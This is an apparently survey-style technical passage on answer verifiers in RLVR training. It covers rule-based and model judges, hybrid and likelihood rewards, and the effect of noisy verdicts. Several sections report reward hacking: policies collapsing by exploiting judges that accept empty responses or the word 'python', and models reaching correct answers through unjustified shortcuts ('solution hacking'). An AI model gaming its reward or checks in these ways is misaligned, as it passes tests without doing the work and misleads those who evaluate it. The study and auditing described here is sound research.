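Training a model to check answers can make up for a large difference in size, since the smallest xVerify beats a general model 64 times as large. But Qwen3-14B, a general model, does as well as the largest xVerify when given room to reason. The larger Qwen3-32B scores only 84.7%. xVerify is weakest in mathematics, which is a drawback because so much RLVR uses mathematics questions.

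These rankings vary between tests. general-verifier comes last in this table, but it did best when Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. It recovered 86% of the correct ones, compared with 78% for the 3-billion-parameter xVerify. Huang and colleagues gave it a short extracted answer, whereas in VerifyBench it read full responses averaging about 4,600 tokens. Li and colleagues also used xVerify's own prompt for every model, which may have given xVerify an advantage.

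Models also tend to make different errors from rules. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on MATH-500 in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. They also cite the work behind CompassVerifier, another trained verifier, which found that most responses on which verifiers disagreed were wrong. This suggests that model judges lean toward accepting. AceMath-7B-RM was an exception in another study in the survey, where it accepted only 2% of wrong responses and rejected 39% of correct ones, nearly the reverse of its behavior at the low cutoff above. The wrong responses in that study were synthetic and may have been easier to spot.

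### Rules first, then a model

Rules rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics, so a *hybrid verifier*, such as the one in the TinyV project, uses a language model only to review the answers that the rules reject.

The rules also make up for some of the model's weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, tends to overthink easy comparisons. On the four mathematics sets from Huang and colleagues, it accepted an average of 76% of correct responses on its own, while Math-Verify accepted 93%. Together they accepted 96%, but precision fell from 99.5% to 98%.

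Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using different verifiers. Each step used 1,024 questions, with eight rollouts per question. The first two result columns are averages over six mathematics tests, and the last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA.

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
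| None (untrained policy) | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Hybrid, small general model | 57.3% | – | – |
| Hybrid, general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Hybrid, R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

On DeepScaleR, the hybrid with the small general model beat rules alone by 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. Giving the rules-only run more computation didn't close the gap. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%. In general science, the 3.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is about seven questions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, although rules miss more than half of the correct answers in the general-science training set.

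To check the rewards, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses. In most runs, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. With the R1-Distill-Verifier hybrid, the two diverged after about 450 steps. The training reward rose sharply, GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. The reward and the grades also diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run, so the 55.6% doesn't reflect the collapse.

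Fine-tuning made R1-Distill-Verifier more accurate than the small general model it came from, raising recall from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73% on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned verifiers are especially easy to exploit, but they detected no reward hacking in runs with general-verifier, which is also fine-tuned and also reasons before giving a verdict. R1-Distill-Verifier's prompt also included the question, while the small general model's prompt contained only the two answers.

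A training run without reward hacking doesn't prove that a verifier is safe. When Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on deliberately bad answers, the small general model and general-verifier were also easy to fool. They suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the small general model's weaknesses.

xVerify held up better, both on the deliberately bad answers and in training. In a DeepScaleR run with the 3-billion-parameter version as the second stage, the training reward never differed from GPT-4o's grades by more than 0.004, and the policy scored 21.7% on AIME 2024 at step 550. Huang and colleagues think it helps that xVerify writes no reasoning, since a bad response then has no intermediate text to steer. That is plausible, and xVerify seems the better choice on this evidence, but it comes from a single run with one policy.

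Some judges accept responses that have no content. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a policy trained against one of these judges collapsed until about 94% of its outputs were empty in this way. Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge on cut-off responses labeled as incorrect, which reduced its acceptance of empty responses to 0.1%, but they tested it only on fixed responses, not as a reward.

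*AdvJudge-Zero*, also in the survey, did test hardening during GRPO training. Fine-tuning the judge on known weaknesses cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. It also eliminated collapses, of which there had been eight across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that fooled the hardened judges about 9% to 31% of the time. The experiment used only one policy and one judge.

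### Combining a score with the rules

Tao and colleagues use rules to accept or reject responses, and a reward model to rank the accepted responses and the rejected ones separately. Their method, HERO, rescales the reward model's scores so that rejected responses get between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. With small values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, such as 0.05, an accepted response always gets a higher reward than a rejected one. A group still provides a training signal when the rules accept or reject every response in it.

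That signal can be stronger than its small range suggests. If all eight rollouts are rejected and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, $\alpha$ cancels, as the format weight did, and the reward model alone determines the update. If all eight answers really are wrong, the update pushes the policy toward the wrong responses that the reward model scores highest.

It still seems to have helped. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 questions with easy-to-check answers and tested it on four mathematics sets. The average was 56.4% with the reward model alone, 58.3% with rules alone and 62.0% with HERO. When they trained it on 2,000 questions with hard-to-check answers instead, the average was 55.1% with the reward model alone, 47.4% with rules alone and 56.8% with HERO. Rules alone left the model slightly below the 48.2% it started from, so even a noisy score was much more useful than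 rules that rarely accepted anything.

### Why a more accurate verifier may add little

xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. The results from Huang and colleagues show something similar. Combined with Math-Verify, general-verifier accepts about 99% of correct mathematics responses and the small general model about 96%, yet the two hybrids trained policies of almost the same quality.

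One reason is that good rules wrongly reject few correct mathematics answers, which leaves little for a model to recover. Missing a few correct answers also tends to weaken an update rather than reverse it. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the rules miss one. The three accepted rollouts each get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five get −0.77. The four correct rollouts still average +0.77, compared with +1 under a perfect verifier, so the update still favors correct answers, at about three quarters of the strength.

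The policy also adapts to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with Math-Verify learned to box their answers so that the verifier would accept them. In a test on a fixed set of responses, every unboxed answer counts as a failure of the rule-based verifier, but during training the policy can learn to avoid these failures. A model verifier that accepts many answer formats therefore has less of an advantage as training goes on.

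Large differences in judge accuracy do matter. The survey cites a second benchmark, also named VerifyBench, in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A trainer can also do without a checker. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, introduce a method called VeriFree, in which the policy writes its reasoning as usual but the trainer replaces its answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability that the policy itself assigns to that answer:

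$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y^\star$ the reference answer and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. Computing this takes one pass through the policy, with no second model in memory.

In the dice question from earlier, the reference answer is 1/3. After a certain piece of reasoning, the policy might write 1/3 with probability 0.6, 12/36 with probability 0.3 and something wrong with probability 0.1. If the trainer samples an answer and requires an exact match, the reward is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. The average reward is the same, but the training signal is less noisy because the reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples.

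VeriFree is therefore equivalent, on average, to exact matching. It is equivalent to rewarding correctness only if there is exactly one correct way to write the answer. A good verifier would accept 12/36 and give this reasoning an average reward of 0.9, so VeriFree's reward is a third too low. VeriFree avoids the false positives of a model judge but has the same false negatives as exact matching.

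The update also makes the reference answer more likely, in proportion to the same probability. If the reasoning leads to 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the policy assigns a low probability to 6, so the update barely trains it to write 6 after that reasoning. Some earlier methods give this part of the update full weight even when the probability is low, which could teach a policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

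Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields to compare VeriFree, which uses no checker, with general-verifier. VeriFree performed about as well or better. On MMLU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. The verifier's reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers longer or shorter than the reference, so the two methods differed in more than how they judged correctness.

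The under-crediting seems to do little harm in mathematics. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to the training data, scores improved only slightly. This would make sense if the policy soon learns to write answers in the same form as the reference answers.

Longer answers are a bigger problem. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a 100-token answer with a probability of 0.95 per token gets a reward of about 0.006. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. Another method, RLPR, averages the token probabilities instead, which Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, write as

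$$R(z) = \frac{1}{|y^\star|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|} \pi_\theta\big(y^\star_t \mid x, z, y^\star_{<t}\big)$$

where $|y^\star|$ is the number of tokens in the reference answer. The 100-token answer now gets 0.95.

Averaging can also reward wrong reasoning. Suppose the reference is "sodium chloride", with each word as one token, and the reasoning wrongly points to potassium chloride. The policy might give "sodium" a probability of 0.02 and then "chloride" 0.98. VeriFree's reward would be about 0.02, but the average would be 0.5. If the reasoning is right but the policy is more likely to write "NaCl", both methods reward the reasoning too little.

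Even so, RLPR's score seems to separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, it ranks a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for rules.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several of these rewards using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. On MATH and DeepScaleR, they all did about equally well and slightly better than right-or-wrong rewards. On long proofs and free-form answers, VeriFree's reward was too close to zero for the policy to learn. The logarithm of the probability was the only reward that worked in every setting. On long answers, however, it did no better than training the model to imitate the reference answers, and the chain of thought shrank early in training and stayed very short.

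## What wrong verdicts do to training

Huang and colleagues warn that a verifier's accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful it is for training. A policy can learn well from a verifier that makes many mistakes and collapse under one that makes fewer, as happened with R1-Distill-Verifier. Error rates still matter, and for the simplest kind of error a short formula shows how much.

### Errors that depend only on correctness

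Suppose a verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability $\rho_+$ and rejects any correct one with probability $\rho_-$, whatever else the response contains. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,c$$

Right and wrong answers both collect the $\rho_+$, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is the true correctness multiplied by

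$$J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. For the rule-based verifier and the model judge whose MATH-500 error rates appeared earlier, it works out as follows:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | Average reward if correct | Average reward if wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
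| Rule-based | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.50 |

With the judge, the average update points the same way as with a perfect verifier but is about half as strong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to a whole training run. They track $p$, the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest case, with learning rate $\eta$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, it changes at the rate

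$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is below zero, wrong answers eventually replace correct ones. A verifier with $J = 0.5$ should eventually produce the same result as a perfect one but take about twice as long. This assumes that the policy sometimes gets the question right.

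Dividing by the standard deviation complicates the factor of two, because errors change the spread of the rewards as well as their averages. In a large group, a correct response's average advantage exceeds a wrong one's by $J/\sigma$:

| Share of rollouts that are correct | Perfect verifier | Rule-based | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

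False positives do the most damage on hard questions. On a question that the policy solves half the time, the judge preserves 51% of the signal, about what we would expect from $J$. On a question it solves 10% of the time, the judge preserves only 31%, because it accepts three or four wrong answers for every correct one, so the correct ones no longer stand out. (In groups of eight, the figure is about 41%, because many groups have no correct rollout and would give no signal even with a perfect verifier.)

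The drift penalty in the original GRPO matters more for where training ends. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles at a balance point that depends on $J$. Random errors then lower the final accuracy, and training for more steps can't restore it.

### Rewards flipped at random

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no drift penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

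| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The effect of training reverses at $J = 0$. Even training with a verifier at $J = -0.1$, which is only slightly worse than a coin toss, wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that every positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the scores still well apart.

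Of the two verifiers with $J = 0.3$, the one with false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues link this to their results for late training, but those results imply the opposite, because wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The difference fits early training better. At a solve rate of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. Using groups of eight narrows that gap but doesn't reverse it.

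Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO and reversed the rewards for a randomly chosen share of the problems, so that every correct rollout got 0 and every wrong one got 1. With 40% of problems reversed, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when none were reversed. With 50% reversed, training failed. Both results fit the formula, since $J$ is 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%.

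The 72% is weaker evidence of tolerance for wrong verdicts than it looks, because the same model peaked at 70.21% when the reward ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "we know that". Its accuracy later fell as its reasoning ran past the length limit, but most of the climb from 5% evidently didn't depend on the verdicts. Tolerance also varies with the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when verdicts were reversed on 30% of questions, where $J$ is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

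Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on all responses to a question because they expected flipping single verdicts to do little beyond slowing training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that single flips did more harm. Their best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run when they reversed up to 15% of groups, but fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points when they flipped 10% of individual verdicts. Silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward, may explain the difference. If a trainer reverses a group of eight wrong answers, all eight get a reward of 1 and the group stays silent. If the trainer instead flips each verdict with 10% probability, about 57% of such groups will contain at least one false positive, which GRPO will reinforce strongly.

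### Why the formula fails when errors follow a pattern

The derivation of $J$ assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. If it also depends on other features of the response, subtracting the group's mean reward removes only the average false-positive rate, and responses with an above-average chance of being wrongly accepted keep an advantage.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also any response containing the word "python". If 1% of wrong responses contain the word, the false-positive rate is 1% and $J$ is 0.99, which is better than the rule-based verifier above. But $J$ measures the verifier on the policy's current responses, and training can make the word more common.

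Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this verifier and several others on sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The exact answers are known, so they could add one error at a time to a perfect verifier and track true accuracy throughout. They trained two base models for 500 steps with DAPO, using four rollouts per question. The table shows pass@1 on new sums:

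| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common LaTeX command | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
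| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three outcomes. With random errors or patterned false negatives, training is *delayed* but mostly catches up, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when half of its correct answers went unrewarded. With the 10% tolerance or "Certainly", accuracy rises and then reaches a *plateau*, because almost every rollout soon earns the reward and most groups have no reward differences to learn from. With "python", accuracy *collapses*.

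The two words did such different damage because of what the models wrote around them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They score the untrained model's responses with the perfect verifier and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. The result is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than other responses to the same question. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

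| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

At the start of training, "Let me verify" and "reason step by" are about equally strong signs of a wrong answer. Rewarding "Let me verify" did almost no harm, but rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions without ever answering. The difference probably depends on whether the policy first learns to add or to produce the phrase, since either a correct sum or the phrase earns full reward. If the phrase starts out rare, the policy may learn to add first. Once most rollouts are correct, the phrase brings hardly any advantage.

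Whether a false positive harms training therefore depends on the policy being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model trained with the "python" verifier learned almost as well as it would have with a perfect verifier, because it never wrote the word. The trigger also has to work reliably to do harm. When "python" produced a false positive only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it and training was close to normal.

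In two further experiments, the verifier's initial error rate predicted little about how training would turn out. The first removed half of the tolerance around the right answer, so the verifier accepted near misses only above it or only below it. This verifier makes fewer errors than the symmetric one, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward consistently pushed their answers in one direction. In the second, the verifier rejected every response in English. Its false-negative rate started near 100%, which puts $J$ near zero, but this only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words that confused the language detector.

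Training on decimal sums with injected triggers is very different from training with a real verifier, which may have several weaknesses at once. But exploitable false positives also occur in practice, as with the judges that accepted empty responses.

### Patterned errors with no general trick

Some errors follow a pattern but don't give the policy a general way to earn reward. The main example is a wrong reference answer, which rewards one particular wrong answer to one question. Learning that answer doesn't help with other questions.

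In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used as wrong labels the seemingly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to DeepScaleR questions, but found that 16.4% of them were correct. After removing those, they had 12,769 questions with wrong references, which they used to train the same model with GRPO.

A model trained entirely on wrong reference answers scored lower than one trained on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than a model trained only to put its answer in a box. As the share of wrong references rose from 10% to 100%, the drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

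The formula is also inaccurate when every reference is wrong, but here it is too pessimistic. The verifier then rejects all correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so $J$ is below zero and accuracy should fall toward zero. The trained model still did slightly better than the untrained one with a single attempt at each question, though it did worse with several. During training it received about two and a half times as much reward as the model with correct references, because the answer key contained mistakes it already tended to make. It got this reward by repeating those mistakes on individual questions rather than by finding a trick that works on every question.

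References with no connection to the question did more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as the reference answers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. Almost no rollouts match a random integer, so the rare match gets a very large advantage, which may explain the drop.

They also tested human errors, using a sample of 600 database questions from BIRD, where the model has to write a query. The reference was wrong for 62% of them. Training on the corrected sample instead of the original improved five models by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

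Loose unit tests seem to do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on a programming dataset's own tests, which let some faulty programs through, with training on stricter ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

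### Whether an imperfect verifier is good enough

The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang's title. Gupta and Joshi explain the conflict by the type of error. Randomly flipped verdicts cancel out over many questions, but wrong reference answers drawn from the model's own mistakes keep reinforcing those mistakes.

The papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's models lost 1.5 points with 10% of references wrong, and Plesner and colleagues' models stayed within 2 points with verdicts reversed for up to 15% of groups. With half the references wrong, Zhu and Kang's models trailed clean training by a little over 3 points on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues' models lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with verdicts reversed for 40% of questions.

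The difference is in what each loss is compared with. A loss of 3.8 points is small next to a rise from 5% to 72%. Zhu and Kang compare their 3-point loss with the 9-point gap between correct references and entirely wrong ones, so it is a third of what the answer key contributes. Their comparison is better for judging a verifier because it leaves out gains that a model can make without correct verdicts.

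Both sets of results suggest that a mathematics dataset with a few percent of wrong references would lose a point or two at most. They offer little evidence about false positives that the policy can trigger. Plesner and colleagues also found that a model with 4 billion parameters made a poor verifier. The policy's best reward stalled at 0.704 with that model, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier.

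Random errors also lowered scores in experiments from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a drift penalty and no clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Correcting the gradient

If random errors only shrink the signal, a trainer who knows the error rates can scale it back up. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), by Cai, Wang and colleagues, proposes two ways to do this. The *backward correction* undoes the formula for the average reward:

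$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

With the model judge's error rates, an accepted response gets a reward of +1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. Because the judge accepts 83.8% of correct answers, the average reward for a correct answer is 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0, and both averages are the same as with a perfect verifier.

This correction is less powerful than it sounds. GRPO's normalization would cancel it, just as it cancels DAPO's −1, so the trainer has to apply the correction after normalizing. Even then, Egashira and colleagues point out that the effect of such corrections is much like changing the learning rate. The stretching also magnifies the randomness in the verdicts, tenfold if $J$ is 0.1.

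The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. To see how that can work, give each accepted response a weight of $\rho_-$ and each rejected one a weight of $-(1-\rho_-)$. A correct response then averages zero:

$$(1-\rho_-)\,\rho_- - \rho_-\,(1-\rho_-) = 0$$

A wrong response averages $-J$. On average, the update therefore pushes wrong answers down and leaves correct ones alone, which is the right direction at any false-positive rate that keeps $J$ positive. The trainer can estimate $\rho_-$ during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rule-based verifier's rejections.

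Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when Cai and colleagues added false negatives that depended on format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of labeled responses and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics, where reward models supplied the reward.

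The forward correction brought no consistent improvement over plain GRPO when half of the references were wrong, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates. Neither did four other variants, including DAPO. The correction's failure makes sense because an overall error rate doesn't identify which references are wrong. According to the survey, nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can trigger. There is no obvious reason why rescaling would help, since the response with the trigger would still get the same reward as a correct one.

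More data from the same verifier can't reveal whether it accepts wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two worlds with the same questions, policy and verifier. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Since the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, training produces the same responses, rewards and gradients, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit in which someone checks a sample of accepted answers.

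Moya and colleagues also show why waiting is risky. The pull toward wrong responses that the verifier accepts is partly proportional to their share of all accepted responses, so it tends to strengthen as they become more common. The analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response.

Outside checks have to be frequent to stop a collapse. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one on some training steps. When they did this on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but the "python" runs still collapsed. Preventing that collapse required the perfect verifier on half the steps. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

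### Errors that cluster by question

The corrections also assume that errors are independent, but errors within a group don't seem to be. Verifier failures on the same question have a correlation of 0.53, so eight rollouts average out the verifier's errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones would. Going from 8 rollouts to 64 would raise that equivalent number only to 1.9.

Clustering changes how the loss from false negatives is spread across questions. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct and the verifier rejects 10.4% of correct answers. If the errors were independent, it would reject all four about once in 8,500 groups. If they were perfectly correlated, it would do so about once in ten. The average $J$ is the same in both cases, but with perfectly correlated errors a tenth of the questions lose all their signal each time they come up, while with independent errors every question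 loses about a tenth. The survey lists the effect of group size on correlated errors as an open question.

### What to measure and report

Most papers don't describe their verifier well enough for readers to tell which of these cases applies. Gupta and Joshi therefore propose a reporting protocol. Papers that follow it would state the verifier's name, version and extraction settings and, separately, the grader used in testing. They would also report false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and the results of deliberate attempts to fool any model judge.

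Measuring at the end of training is probably the most valuable of these. At the start, the "python" verifier looked nearly perfect and the one that rejected English looked useless. By the end, the "python" verifier's false-positive rate would have revealed its flaw. The protocol also includes plotting a trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward, which shows when the two diverge.

An audit can be small. If a person checks 200 accepted answers and finds none wrong, the share of wrong ones is probably below 1.5%. Because errors cluster by question, the answers should come from 200 different questions rather than eight from each of 25 questions.

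The remaining items concern how far a result generalizes. They include several random seeds, audited reference answers, pass@k alongside pass@1, and more than one model family. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and Llama's results with reversed rewards suggest that other families may tolerate errors less well.

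## Right answers without valid reasoning

Suppose a question asks for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers. A policy could add up the first few, notice that the totals 1, 4, 9 and 16 are squares, and answer 2,500 without showing why the pattern continues. Even a perfect verifier gives the response full reward, because the answer is correct. The same approach fails on a puzzle that asks for the largest number of regions made inside a circle by joining points on it with straight lines. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31 instead of the 32 that the pattern predicts.

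An outcome reward discourages shortcuts, such as looking for a pattern or testing likely values, when they fail more often than the alternative. Suppose four of eight rollouts try to derive the answer and the other four take a shortcut. On a moderately hard question, three derivations and one shortcut might succeed, so GRPO gives the derivations an average advantage of +0.5 and the shortcuts −0.5. On a harder question, all four derivations might fail while one shortcut succeeds, which gives the derivations an average of −0.38 and the shortcuts +0.38. We should therefore expect shortcuts mainly on questions that the policy can't yet solve properly. Unlike a blind guess at a letter, a search for a pattern or a likely value can work on many different questions, so training can reinforce it repeatedly.

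### An audit of eleven models

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often finished models engage in *solution hacking*. A response does this when it reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that doesn't independently establish the answer. Using a different method from the reference solution doesn't count. Shortcuts that can count include searching numerically, stopping an enumeration at the first value that fits, generalizing from a few cases, and recalling a formula or an answer and checking only that it fits. In one chemistry example, the model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed its metal content matched the 81% in the question, but never calculated the figure for any other thallium salt.

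To calibrate an automatic judge, the researchers had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, one expert per solution. The judge is a majority vote of three language models, none of which votes on its own solutions. It agreed with the experts 75% of the time. That is only moderately good, because the experts found hacking in 35% of the solutions, so labeling every solution clean would have matched them 65% of the time.

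The judge flagged far more solutions on harder problems, the hardest of which came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert-written questions:

| Problems | All models | Strongest version in each family |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| HLE | 37.4% | 26.3% |

These rates include flagged solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition requires a correct one. The share of correct answers that the judge flagged is more relevant to test scores. Eight of the eleven models, on competition and HLE problems combined, show the range:

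| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

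GPT-5.5 drops from first to third when the flagged answers don't count. Ren and colleagues write that the flagged share grows steeply as models get weaker, but that trend depends mostly on the two weakest models. GPT-5.2 has less than half the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and a slightly lower flagged share.

They also call all their rates lower bounds, because the judge missed 39% of the solutions that the experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean ones. At those error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30% of solutions are hacked. The 37.4% on HLE is therefore probably too low, but the 16.1% for the strongest models on competition problems could be largely false alarms. The judge probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary solutions than on the 300, which the researchers chose to include more suspicious ones. A separate correction for this sampling,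 applied to an earlier version of the judge, raised the estimates in all three subjects. The exact rates are uncertain, but errors of this size can't explain the rise from 2.2% to 37.4%.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that training with an outcome reward encourages hacking because guessing and checking always beats giving up. They trained no models to test this, and some of their results don't fit it neatly. GPT-4.1, which has the highest flagged share, isn't a reasoning model. Across successive versions, the hacking rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% for GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% for Gemini, although the newer versions presumably had at least as much reinforcement learning. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2%. Training could favor shortcuts on hard questions and still make shortcuts rarer overall, because the model can solve more questions properly.

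*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* offers more direct evidence from models trained on two combinatorial problems, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence, with questions chosen to have a single best solution. Scores improved, but often because training reinforced superficial heuristics.

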